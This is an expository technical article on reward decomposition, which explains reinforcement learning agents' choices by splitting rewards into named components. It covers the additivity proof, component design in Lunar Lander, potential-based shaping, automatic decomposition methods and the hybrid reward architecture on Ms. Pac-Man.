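# Reward decomposition explanations for reinforcement learning agents

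## What reward decomposition is and what it explains

Reward decomposition is a way of explaining why a reinforcement learning agent prefers one action to another. Such an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and it usually receives the reward as one number per step. In reward decomposition, the designer splits that number into named parts, such as progress, fuel and crashes, and the agent learns a separate forecast for each part. People can then understand a decision by comparing the forecasts for two actions part by part.

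*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may have swerved to earn reward for getting closer to the goal, or to avoid a penalty for hitting an obstacle. The agent driving the car has a single score for each action, and it swerved because that action scored higher. The scores are enough to drive the car, but they don't show which reason led it to swerve. A developer needs that reason to know whether the car will also swerve on an empty track.

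### States, rewards and Q-values

At each time step the agent observes a *state* (its position and speed, say, and what lies ahead), takes an *action* (steer left, hold the line, brake), receives a *reward* and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. The aim of learning is a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards after discounting. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

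$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A reward of 10 received ten steps from now counts for about 3.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 9 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The score in the racing example is a *Q-value*. For a policy $\pi$, the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The first action need not be the one $\pi$ would pick, so Q-values can be used to compare what the agent did with what it might have done instead. The later actions do depend on $\pi$, so a Q-value is always specific to a policy.

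An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value acts *greedily*. While it learns, it also needs *exploration*, because if it always acted greedily it would never find out what the other actions lead to. A common method is to take a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. Juozapaitis and colleagues start with $\varepsilon$ at 0.9, lower it to 0.1 and keep it there.

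On-policy learning estimates the Q-values of the policy that the agent follows while gathering experience, including its random moves. SARSA, the standard example, moves its estimate for the current step toward $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes in the next state $s'$. Off-policy learning estimates the Q-values of a policy other than the one used to gather experience. Q-learning, the standard example, moves its estimate toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, as if the agent would act greedily from the next step on.

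Neither kind of learning explains why an agent prefers one action to another. Erwig, Fern and colleagues show this in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, using a small grid where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit. Each fruit earns 2 points, and lightning, which strikes at random, costs a point and ends the game. In one state, the trained agent's Q-values favour moving right. But the four Q-values, one per direction, don't show which fruit the agent is heading for, or whether the risk of lightning made the other directions look worse.

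### Splitting the reward

The remedy is to stop adding the parts together before the agent sees them. Let $C$ be a set of *reward components*. At each step the environment now supplies a list of numbers, the *vector reward*, with one entry $R_c(s,a)$ for each component $c$, and the entries add up to the old reward:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$$

Decomposing a reward often takes little work, because the code that computes it already contains the parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite the video game Dota 2, where the learning agent's reward was a sum of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Erwig and colleagues use nine components in the fruit game, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. After the reward is decomposed, the agent still tries to maximise the total.

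Each component has its own Q-value, the *component value* $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$, which counts only rewards of type $c$. The method relies on the component values adding up to the ordinary Q-value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof, which is shortened below. Every expectation is over trajectories in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

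$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_c \sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_c \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of a Q-value. The second replaces the reward with the sum of its components, and the third adds the same terms in a different order. The last line uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The rule holds even when the components depend on one another, as they do in a race, where a crash stops further progress.

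MacGlashan and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which each reward component has a weight and the component values are summed with the same weights. They also note that requiring a sum is less restrictive than it looks, because each component can be any function of the state. However, a reward that multiplied speed by safety would have to be a single component, which the method could not split into speed and safety parts.

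The component values add up to the total only if they all describe the same policy. This condition is easy to miss because it is expressed by a subscript, the $\pi$ repeated on every line.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) states that values that are each optimal for their own reward component do not generally add up to the optimal value of the total reward, whereas the component values of one fixed policy do add up to that policy's total value, even if it picks actions at random. For example, suppose a car reaches a fork with a coin worth 10 at the end of each branch, and the race ends when it reaches either coin. Without discounting, the optimal value just before the fork is 10 for the left coin alone and 10 for the right coin alone. These add up to 20, but the car can collect only one coin. Under the policy "always go left",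 the component values are 10 and 0, which add up to the 10 points the car will collect.

### Reading an explanation

Here is the racing decision again, with made-up numbers. A crash costs 10 points and ends the race.

| Action | Progress | Crashes | Fuel | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 7.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 5.0 |
| Hold the line | 8.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference | −1.0 | +4.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 |

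The agent swerves to avoid a crash. It predicts that swerving will bring slightly less progress and a slightly higher fuel cost, but a much smaller crash penalty.

A second agent could have the same totals, 5 and 2, but with component values of 8.0, −1.5 and −1.5 for swerving and 4.5, −1.5 and −1.0 for holding the line. It predicts the same crash penalty either way. It swerves because swerving is faster, and would presumably do so even without the obstacle. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two agents apart.

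The bottom row of the table is called a reward difference explanation. When there are many components, a minimal sufficient explanation lists only the few that decide the comparison.

A crash value reflects both how likely a crash is and how soon it would happen. If a crash carries a penalty of 10, a value of −5.0 could mean an even chance of crashing right now. With a discount factor of 0.9, it could also mean a certain crash six or seven steps away, because discounting shrinks the delayed penalty to about 5. It is therefore accurate to say that the agent predicts a smaller crash penalty, but the table doesn't show that the agent considers a crash less likely.

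The numbers are also forecasts and can be wrong. This kind of agent adds up its component estimates for each action and acts on the totals, so the row for an action always sums to the score behind the choice, even when the estimates are inaccurate. MacGlashan and colleagues warn against treating value estimates, which are the agent's beliefs, as the truth about what will happen.

### From coordination to explanation

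Researchers split rewards for other purposes before anyone used the parts as explanations. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to build a complex agent out of simple ones, each with its own reward, and to coordinate them by taking the action with the largest summed Q-value. In 2017 van Seijen and colleagues split the reward to speed up learning, reasoning that each part depends on fewer features of the state and is therefore easier to predict. Erwig and colleagues turned to explanation in 2018, while working on programs in which the programmer leaves some choices for reinforcement learning to fill in. They saw that their learning problem was identical to Russell and Zimdars's, with reward types in place of agents, so they could use an existing algorithm. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning agents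 in general and gave the first proof that an off-policy method can learn the correct component values, at least when the agent stores its values in a table. The same year Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed bar charts of the component values to people with no training in AI.

The method is still in use, often as part of a larger system. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a language model that reads the code of a reward function, identifies its components and rewrites the function to return them separately. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) similarly splits the value of a player's action into tactical features. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the 2019 method to show when each kind of reward is expected to arrive, which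 would distinguish the imminent crash from the distant one in the example above.

Reward decomposition is a small family of methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Reward decomposition falls in the last category, where 54 works explain an action by the features of the state that mattered most to it, for instance with a saliency map, an image that highlights the influential parts of the agent's input. Another 31 works explain an action by its expected outcomes. Ten of those describe the outcome as a reward, and eight of the ten use reward decomposition.

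Saliency maps and component values provide different information. A saliency map of the racing game might highlight the obstacle, suggesting that it affected the decision without showing how. The component values show that the agent predicts a crash penalty, but not which object on the track led to that prediction. Anderson and colleagues therefore computed a separate saliency map for each component, so that a person could investigate what influenced any one component's value.

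Researchers classify reward decomposition in different ways. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) group it with explanations that refer to the agent's training or to the definition of its task, because the components are pieces of the reward function and the designer normally separates them before learning starts. They add that such an explanation alone gives a developer little to act on, because it may show an odd component value without showing which training experiences produced it.

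### Two questions to ask of any explanation

A reward decomposition explanation depends on which components the designer chose. As van Seijen and colleagues observe, a reward can be split in infinitely many ways. The additivity proof holds for all of them. Suppose the designer of the racing game had merged crashes and fuel into a single component called "penalties". Swerving would score 7.0 for progress and −2.0 for penalties, and holding the line would score 8.0 and −6.0. The totals and the policy would stay the same, and every number would be correct. But the explanation would show swerving ahead by 4 points on penalties and would no longer show that it burns more fuel.

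Component values can also describe a different policy from the one people want explained. Anderson and colleagues trained an agent with an on-policy method on a simple strategy game. Its greedy policy appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option, yet the component values for damage to friends were strongly negative, often even for actions that attacked an enemy. The researchers traced this to the training method, which learns while it explores. The values reflected the exploring agent's random moves, some of which hit friends, whereas the greedy policy makes no random moves.

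## Choosing the reward components

Most designers start from an existing reward function. They can use the terms that the code adds up as components, split some of them further by object or event, and move terms that only guide learning into their own components. They should then check that the components still add up to the original reward. Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a small rocket with a main engine and two side engines, illustrates these choices well because its code is public and Juozapaitis and colleagues decomposed its reward.

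### From reward code to components

The simulation's code, *lunar_lander.py*, first computes a score for the lander's current situation:

$$\Phi = -100\,(\text{distance to pad}) - 100\,(\text{speed}) - 100\,|\text{tilt}| + 10\,(\text{number of legs touching the ground})$$

At each step the agent receives the change in this score since the previous step, minus 0.3 points if the main engine fired or 0.03 if a side engine fired. On the last step of an episode it receives −100 for a crash or +100 for coming to rest.

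Juozapaitis and colleagues began with five components: crashing, landing safely, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel and shaping (extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning). They then split shaping into its four terms, for tilt, leg contact, distance and speed. This took only a slight change to the simulator.

The labels are imprecise, however. The code also gives −100 when the lander drifts off the side of the screen, and it gives +100 when the lander comes to rest anywhere, on or off the pad. Someone who sees a large negative bar labelled "crash" might think the agent predicts an impact when it actually predicts that it will drift off the screen.

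A single term in the code can also cover several things that a person would want to tell apart, like the fruit locations in Erwig and colleagues' game. In Cliffworld, a small grid, Juozapaitis and colleagues used one component each for cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. The grid has two treasure chests, worth 1 and 15 points, which share the treasure component. An explanation can show that the agent expects treasure, but a person has to work out which chest from the size of the expected reward. Splitting by event makes more sense when one object can produce different rewards, like a ghost that makes the agent lose a life at one moment and earn points at another.

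Shaping rewards need their own components so that a developer can tell whether the agent is pursuing the objective or the shaping rewards. For example, if the designer merged the reward for approaching a landing pad with the bonus for landing, an agent that had learned only to hover near the pad would appear to be trying to land.

Finally, the designer tests the decomposition by comparing the sum of the components with the reward that the original code returns at every step. The obvious decomposition of Lunar Lander fails this test only on the last step of an episode. Suppose the lander crashes with its main engine firing, and its shaping score drops by 20 points in that step. The components are −20 for shaping, −0.3 for fuel and −100 for the crash, which add up to −120.3. But the agent receives −100, because the code replaces the reward on the last step instead of adding to it. The Farama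 Foundation's current documentation, *Lunar Lander*, describes the 100 points as an additional reward, so a designer who relied on it would probably make this mistake. Setting the other components to zero on the last step corrects it. The test also detects anything else the code does to the total after adding the terms, such as clipping it to a fixed range.

### Many splits pass the test

Suppose the reward contains a term $g$, which the designer has counted in component A and could equally well count in component B. Moving it changes the two components to

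$$R_A' = R_A - g, \qquad R_B' = R_B + g$$

The sum is the same as before, so an agent that maximises the total has the same Q-values and the same policy. Each component value shifts by the value of $g$, and so does each difference between two actions. If $\Delta_g$ is the amount by which the preferred action leads on $g$, then

$$\Delta_A' = \Delta_A - \Delta_g, \qquad \Delta_B' = \Delta_B + \Delta_g$$

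A delivery robot in a warehouse might earn reward for approaching its destination and receive a penalty for collisions. To keep it from squeezing past shelves, the designer adds a small reward at every step for distance from the nearest obstacle. This reward could count as progress, since a robot moves faster with open floor around it, or as safety, since the reward discourages collisions. The robot prefers a wide aisle, where forklifts also drive, to a shortcut between the shelves. The made-up numbers below show how much each reward component contributes to that preference.

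| Where the obstacle-distance term goes | Goal | Safety | Obstacle distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the goal component | +4 | −1 | | +3 |
| Into the safety component | −1 | +4 | | +3 |
| Into a component of its own | −1 | −1 | +5 | +3 |

In the top row, the robot appears to take the wide aisle to reach its destination, accepting a little more danger. In the middle row, it appears to take the aisle to be safe, accepting a little less progress. The numbers in both rows are correct. A developer would most want to see the bottom row, because it shows that the robot's reward estimates for the aisle are worse on both of its real objectives, and that it prefers the aisle only because of a term the designer added to help. When people could reasonably disagree about where a term belongs, it's better to keep it separate.

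A reward component can include a term that doesn't exist in the code. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a designer can add any function of the agent's own state to one part of the reward and subtract it from another. Doubling that function doubles its effect on both bars. So unless the function contributes equally to the values of the two actions, a designer could give one bar any length, and the other bar would absorb the difference, because the agent fixes only the total.

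Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that many valid splits are uninteresting. For example, dividing every reward into equal shares would produce a chart of identical bars. Other splits have uses unrelated to explanation. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a split into two channels, one added and one subtracted, so that the learning algorithm can apply a logarithm, which only works on positive numbers. A split must pass the sum test, but passing is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good. Readers of the chart also need each component's definition, because its name may not make clear which terms it includes.

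### How finely to split

Splitting a reward component more finely changes the number of reasons in an explanation. Suppose an agent in a maze game prefers left to right, with an advantage of 6 on fruit and a disadvantage of 5 on ghosts. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, so it needs only one reason here, fruit. If the designer instead gives each of three fruits its own component, with an advantage of 2 each, the explanation needs all three, because two fruits add up to only 4. The agent hasn't changed, so the number of reasons is a poor measure of how complicated a decision was.

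But a coarser split that combined fruit and ghosts into a single bar would hide the trade-off between them, like the merged "penalties" component in the racing game.

How finely to divide the reward depends on the question. "Which fruit does the agent want?" needs a separate component for each fruit, while "Does it want fruit more than it fears ghosts?" is easier to answer with one bar for fruit and one for ghosts. A designer can often have both. As long as all the component values describe the same policy, the value of "fruit" is the sum of the values of the three fruits, so a program can learn the fine components and group them when it draws the chart. If it learns only a combined fruit value, it can't divide that value into three after training. But a finer split gives the agent more forecasts to learn, and each of them can be wrong.

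### When the bar for a shaping term should vanish

Some shaping terms ought to disappear from an explanation altogether. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the optimal policy. Their answer uses a *potential*, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The designer may add a reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ of the form

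$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They also proved that this form is necessary. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make the agent learn a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Now give $F$ a component of its own. Suppose the agent starts in state $s_0 = s$, takes action $a$, then follows a policy $\pi$ until the episode ends in state $s_T$. The component value is

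$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_F^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)\big] - \Phi(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows because neighbouring steps cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts exactly the same amount. Only the potential of the last state and the potential of the first state remain. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, the component value is $-\Phi(s)$. The action $a$ no longer appears in it, so all actions have the same value and the difference between any two of them is zero. (In an episode that never ends, the last term shrinks to nothing, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential stays within bounds.)

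For example, an agent is 3 units from its goal, the potential is minus the distance, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One action leads directly to the goal, and the other leads there by a detour.

| Route | Potentials along the way | Exact form | Discount factor left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3, −1, 0 | 2.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 |
| Detour | −3, −5, −2, 0 | −1.5 + 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 3.0 | −2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.32 |

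With the exact form, the agent later regains all the shaping reward it loses by walking away from the goal. A preference for the direct route therefore has to come from the other components, such as the reward for reaching the goal sooner.

The shaping can still make learning much faster. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The shaping therefore gives the agent a head start without changing its goal. The derivation also provides an accuracy check. Since the true component value is $-\Phi(s)$, any bar that appears for an exact potential-based term is an estimation error.

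Designers often leave out the discount factor and reward the plain change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This equals the exact form plus an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step, so, with terminal potentials still at zero, the component value becomes

$$-\Phi(s) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The extra part depends on which states the agent will visit, and therefore on the action. In the example, it gives the direct route an advantage of 0.58. The problem remains when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Although $1-\gamma$ is then tiny, the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to almost 1 in a long episode, so the extra part is roughly a weighted average of the potentials of the states the agent is expected to visit. It can therefore be as large as the potentials themselves.

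A nonzero terminal potential also leaves a bar, even with the exact form. If the goal in the example had a potential of 10, the direct route would gain $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the detour $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, because the direct route reaches the goal sooner.

The standard Lunar Lander code departs from the exact form in both ways. It rewards the change in score without a discount factor, and because it replaces the reward on the last step, it never subtracts the potential the lander has built up by then. The shaping rewards in an episode so add up to the potential just before the end minus the potential at the start. The lander starts with a potential of about −141 from its distance alone, and a lander resting upright in the middle of the pad has a potential of +20. A perfect landing therefore earns about 160 points of shaping, compared with 100 points for the landing itself. According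 to the documentation, an episode counts as solved at 200 points, and at least half of those have to come from shaping. This makes it less surprising that Juozapaitis and colleagues found shaping terms dominating their agents' decisions.

It also makes shaping hard to distinguish from true objectives. The landing bonus is the same wherever the lander comes to rest, so the distance term is the only part of the reward that favours the pad. If a designer converted the shaping to the exact form, with zero potential at the end, the explanation would be tidier, but the agent would have no reason to land on the pad except to save fuel. Before calling a term "shaping", a designer can check whether the task would be the same without it.

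### Learning the components automatically

If so many splits are possible, perhaps an algorithm could find a good one. Grimm and Singh proposed that each part of the reward should be something an agent can collect without collecting the others. Their network divides every reward among $n$ parts in shares that add up to one, so the sum test holds by construction. For each part $i$ they also train a policy $\pi_i$ that pursues only that part. Writing $U_i^{\pi_j}$ for the amount of part $i$ that the policy pursuing part $j$ can expect to collect, they look for the split that maximises

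$$J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s) - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\Big]$$

The first sum is large when every policy can collect a lot of reward from its own part, which rules out parts that contain no reward. The second sum is small when the policies don't collect reward from each other's parts.

Grimm and Singh first tried this on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With two parts, the network divided the grid into halves. With three, it separated the top half, the bottom left corner and the bottom right corner, and with four, it gave each corner its own part. Some early training runs failed, including one that put all four corners into the same part. To make such failures rarer, they gave extra weight to whichever part was closest to becoming empty.

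Grimm and Singh then split the rewards of three Atari games into two, three, five and eight parts. The network nearly always gave each reward to a single part, with averages from 0.94 to 0.995 on a scale where 1 means that no reward was shared. But the parts mostly corresponded to locations in the game. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, the part of the reward that the agent received depended on where the submarine was on the screen. A person can understand "reward collected near the bottom", but most people wouldn't start by dividing the rewards that way. The method also needs an environment that can return to a chosen state and replay from there, which many environments can't do.

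*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) avoids that requirement. Its agent learns a probability distribution over future reward for each of two or three channels and combines them into a distribution for the total. Training encourages the best actions for different channels to lead to clearly different predictions of the total. On six Atari games, the agent learned better than Rainbow, a strong agent that does not split the reward.

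In Seaquest, one channel was largest when the submarine was near the surface, rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other was largest when it was shooting sharks. When the researchers let each channel control the submarine by itself, the first stayed near the surface, and the second attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. The channels clearly capture something a person can recognise, but the first mixes rescuing divers with staying alive, and the researchers could describe it only after watching it. The training also supplies no separate reward for each channel. The researchers worked the rewards out afterwards from the channels' forecasts, called them arbitrary, and found that they "basically add up" to the original reward. This is a real weakness for an explanation, because nobody can check a channel's forecast against an independently defined reward.

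Some of the same researchers took a different approach in RD2. They consider a component good if it depends on as few features of the state as possible, including at least one that no other component uses. This rules out adding a function to one component and subtracting it from another, because the second would depend only on features that the first already uses. RD2 trains a network to predict components that add up to the observed reward, while training each component to depend on as little of the state as possible.

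In a small test world, an agent gained 2 points for finding treasure and lost 2 for bumping into a monster. The network received only the total, but it still separated the two rewards. When both events happened at once and the total was zero, it predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. It also did well on Atari. UpNDown gives 2 points for jumping on a car and 3 for hitting a flag. In one example of each, the network divided the 2 points into 1.98 and 0.03, and the 3 points into 0.13 and 2.85. The separation was less clean in Gopher, where the network divided the 0.8 points for catching a gopher into 0.21 and 0.61 in one frame. Lin, Yang and colleagues also found that agents learned faster with these parts than with the 2019 method or with Rainbow.

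Of the three methods, RD2 comes closest to producing components that a designer might have written. However, its components only approximately pass the sum test, and the researchers chose games that they knew had several sources of reward. The two earlier methods split Seaquest differently, one by place and the other by activity. Someone still has to choose the criterion that determines which of the many possible splits an automatic method produces, and a criterion that helps an agent learn may not produce components that people find useful.

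TalkToAgent, in which a language model rewrites the reward function, avoids the naming problem because the reward's parts come from code that a person wrote. The model also receives a description of the equipment, which helps it give each component a short name. If the new code fails to run, a second language model suggests a repair. The researchers tried this on a system of four connected water tanks, where the agent controls two pumps. The reward penalises errors in the water level of two tanks and abrupt changes to the pumps, so it has three obvious parts. In one explanation, the system reported that the agent first prioritised the second tank's level, then balanced all three components.

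The component names are meaningful, but there is little evidence that the split is right. *TalkToAgent* reports that its best model chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of questions, and it also measures how reliably the system writes alternative control policies. Neither test covers the decomposed reward. The instructions to the model also don't require the components to add up to the original reward. A rewrite of Lunar Lander's reward function that kept the fuel and shaping terms on the last step would run without error but give the wrong total. Comparing the old and new functions' outputs on recorded steps would catch this with very little effort.

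### The case for choosing by hand

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, defend letting people make the choice. Their method is broader, because the agent predicts features of the future that need not be rewards, but their argument applies to reward components as well. They accept that designing features by hand is controversial in deep learning, but think the benefits usually outweigh the drawbacks where people need informative explanations. Many tasks already come with meaningful quantities, and experts can often supply the rest with reasonable effort. Without such features, an explanation has to rely on something like a saliency map, which may not correspond to any concept people use and which each viewer has to interpret.

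They also suggest including both conditions that hold at the end of an episode, such as a safe landing, and quantities that build up or change during it, such as fuel use, speed and tilt. In Lunar Lander, this produces a list close to the components that Juozapaitis and colleagues took from the code.

The main objection is that an explanation can then refer only to the components the designer chose. Suppose the racing agent swerves because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The crash bar will be long, which accurately reflects what the agent predicts. But there is no component for shadows, so a developer could easily conclude that the agent had detected a real obstacle. Lin, Lam and Fern themselves say that how meaningful an explanation is depends largely on how meaningful its features are.

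This objection also applies to learned components. The researchers named RD2's two channels in UpNDown "cars" and "flags" after looking at what each one responded to. With hand-chosen components, anyone can at least read the code to find out what a label covers. The objection matters less when a developer only asks which rewards the agent expects more of. The designer's list is complete for that question, because the components add up to everything the agent is trying to maximise.

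## Training each component separately: the hybrid reward architecture

The most obvious way to train an agent on several reward components is to treat each one as a separate task. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), introduced by van Seijen and colleagues in 2017, takes this approach. In its basic form, HRA estimates how much of each component the agent could collect if it pursued nothing else, then adds up the estimates for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. HRA can learn quickly, but these estimates make poor explanations because they don't describe what the agent will do.

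Van Seijen and colleagues wanted to speed up learning rather than produce explanations. They noticed that very different sets of Q-values can lead to the same behaviour, since a greedy agent only needs the best action to have the highest value. Some Q-values are also much easier to learn than others. They were therefore willing to replace the true Q-values with easier ones that still led to good play, even though this meant losing the guarantee of an optimal policy.

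A grid with five fruits shows why separate tasks are easier to learn. The true value of a state depends on the best of 120 possible orders for collecting the fruits, while the value of a single fruit depends only on its distance. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a five-by-five grid by calculating exact values for 1,000 states and training a neural network to reproduce them. When the values were exact, an agent played much better with the true values than with the sum of the single-fruit values. But the true values were harder to learn from so few examples, and the network learned fastest when it predicted each fruit's value individually.

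### How HRA learns and acts

HRA uses one neural network with several sets of outputs, called *heads*. Each head belongs to one reward component $k$ and gives a Q-value $Q_k(s,a)$ for every action. The heads can share the network's earlier layers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network computes every head's Q-values for the current state $s$, and the agent adds them up for each action: $Q_{\text{HRA}}(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$.
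2. The agent takes the action with the largest sum, or sometimes a different action in order to explore.
3. The environment returns the next state $s'$ and a separate reward $r_k$ for each component.
4. Each head moves its estimate for the chosen action toward its own target:

$$y_k = r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

This is ordinary Q-learning, run once per component. Q-learning is off-policy, so all the heads can learn from the same experience even though no single head controls the agent. After enough training, each head's values approach the optimal Q-values for its own component.

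The maximum in step 4 causes the problem. Each head takes its own maximum, so the value for a fruit on the left can be calculated as if the agent will go left next, while the value for a fruit on the right is calculated as if it will go right.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a target that replaces the maximum with an average over all the actions in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$y_k = r_k + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} Q_k(s',a')$$

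Every head then predicts what would happen if the agent moved at random after its first action. Both versions are called HRA. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes HRA with the maximum, while *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* describes it with the average. Interpreting an HRA agent's component values therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

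### Collecting fruit and playing Ms. Pac-Man

The first experiment used a 10 by 10 grid with 10 possible fruit locations, 5 of which held a fruit in each episode. The agent earned 1 point per fruit and had 300 steps to collect them all. Van Seijen and colleagues gave each location its own component and compared HRA with DQN, the standard neural network version of Q-learning, using an identical network for both. HRA clearly did better. It performed best with the random-policy target, whereas DQN performed best with its usual target.

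They then removed the inputs that each head didn't need, leaving only the agent's position and that head's fruit. This helped HRA, but DQN got worse with the same smaller network. HRA improved much more when the researchers also specified which states were terminal, because a simple table could then replace the network's hidden layer.

Their second experiment used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own component, and the researchers added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost.

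| Player | Fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A fixed start always begins the game the same way, while a random start has the agent take over at some point in a human's game. HRA scored almost as well with random starts, so it hadn't just memorised one game.

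HRA's program extracted the position of every object from the screen, which made the task easier. But A3C, a widely used learning algorithm, still did badly with similar information (last row of the table), even though it trained on 800 million frames, compared with about 150 million for HRA. HRA also used other knowledge about the game, such as separate values for each of the game's four maps, so the fruit experiment is cleaner evidence that splitting the reward speeds up learning.

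In a further test, the agent reached the game's maximum score of 999,990, which Microsoft announced as a success for its divide-and-conquer method. This agent had an extra head that recorded any sequence of actions that completed a level without losing a life, and replayed it when that level came up again. Replaying works only because the game starts the same way every time. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that this memory doesn't generalise, so the perfect score is weak evidence for HRA itself.

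HRA's scores were impressive in 2017, but other agents have since far exceeded them, and none of those compared here needed a designer to split the reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports 243,401 points on Ms. Pac-Man for MuZero, an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. *Agent57* (2020) describes an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games and scored 63,994 on Ms. Pac-Man. The gap is smaller when the amount of training is closer to HRA's. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists 51,310 points for MuZero and 24,079 for its own agent, Dreamer, after 200 million steps.

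The human record for Ms. Pac-Man is higher still, at 290,090 according to *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent had averaged even 80% of the human records across the Atari games. More recent agents take less computing power to train or do better at the hardest games. The agent in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) came close to the best results after less than a day of training on one desktop computer. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the best scores on ten especially difficult games for an agent that learns from a single stream of experience.

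### Heads that describe a random player

The Ms. Pac-Man agent used the random-policy version of HRA. For each position in the maze, it learned a number between 0 and 1 that reflected how likely a randomly moving player was to get there, and how soon. It valued an object by multiplying the number for the object's current position by a weight, such as 10 for a pellet or −1,000 for a ghost. This made the problem far smaller, because each of the roughly 1,800 position values was learned over only about 1,000 states, compared with around $10^{77}$ for the whole game.

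Random-policy values add up correctly, because they all describe the same policy. But the agent doesn't play at random, so the values don't predict the rewards it will get. The value for a ghost is the penalty that a random player should expect. This differs from the penalty that the agent should expect, since it will try to dodge, and from the penalty that it would face if it did nothing but dodge. Similarly, a pellet at the end of a long corridor has a low value even if the agent is heading straight for it, because a random player would take a long time to get there.

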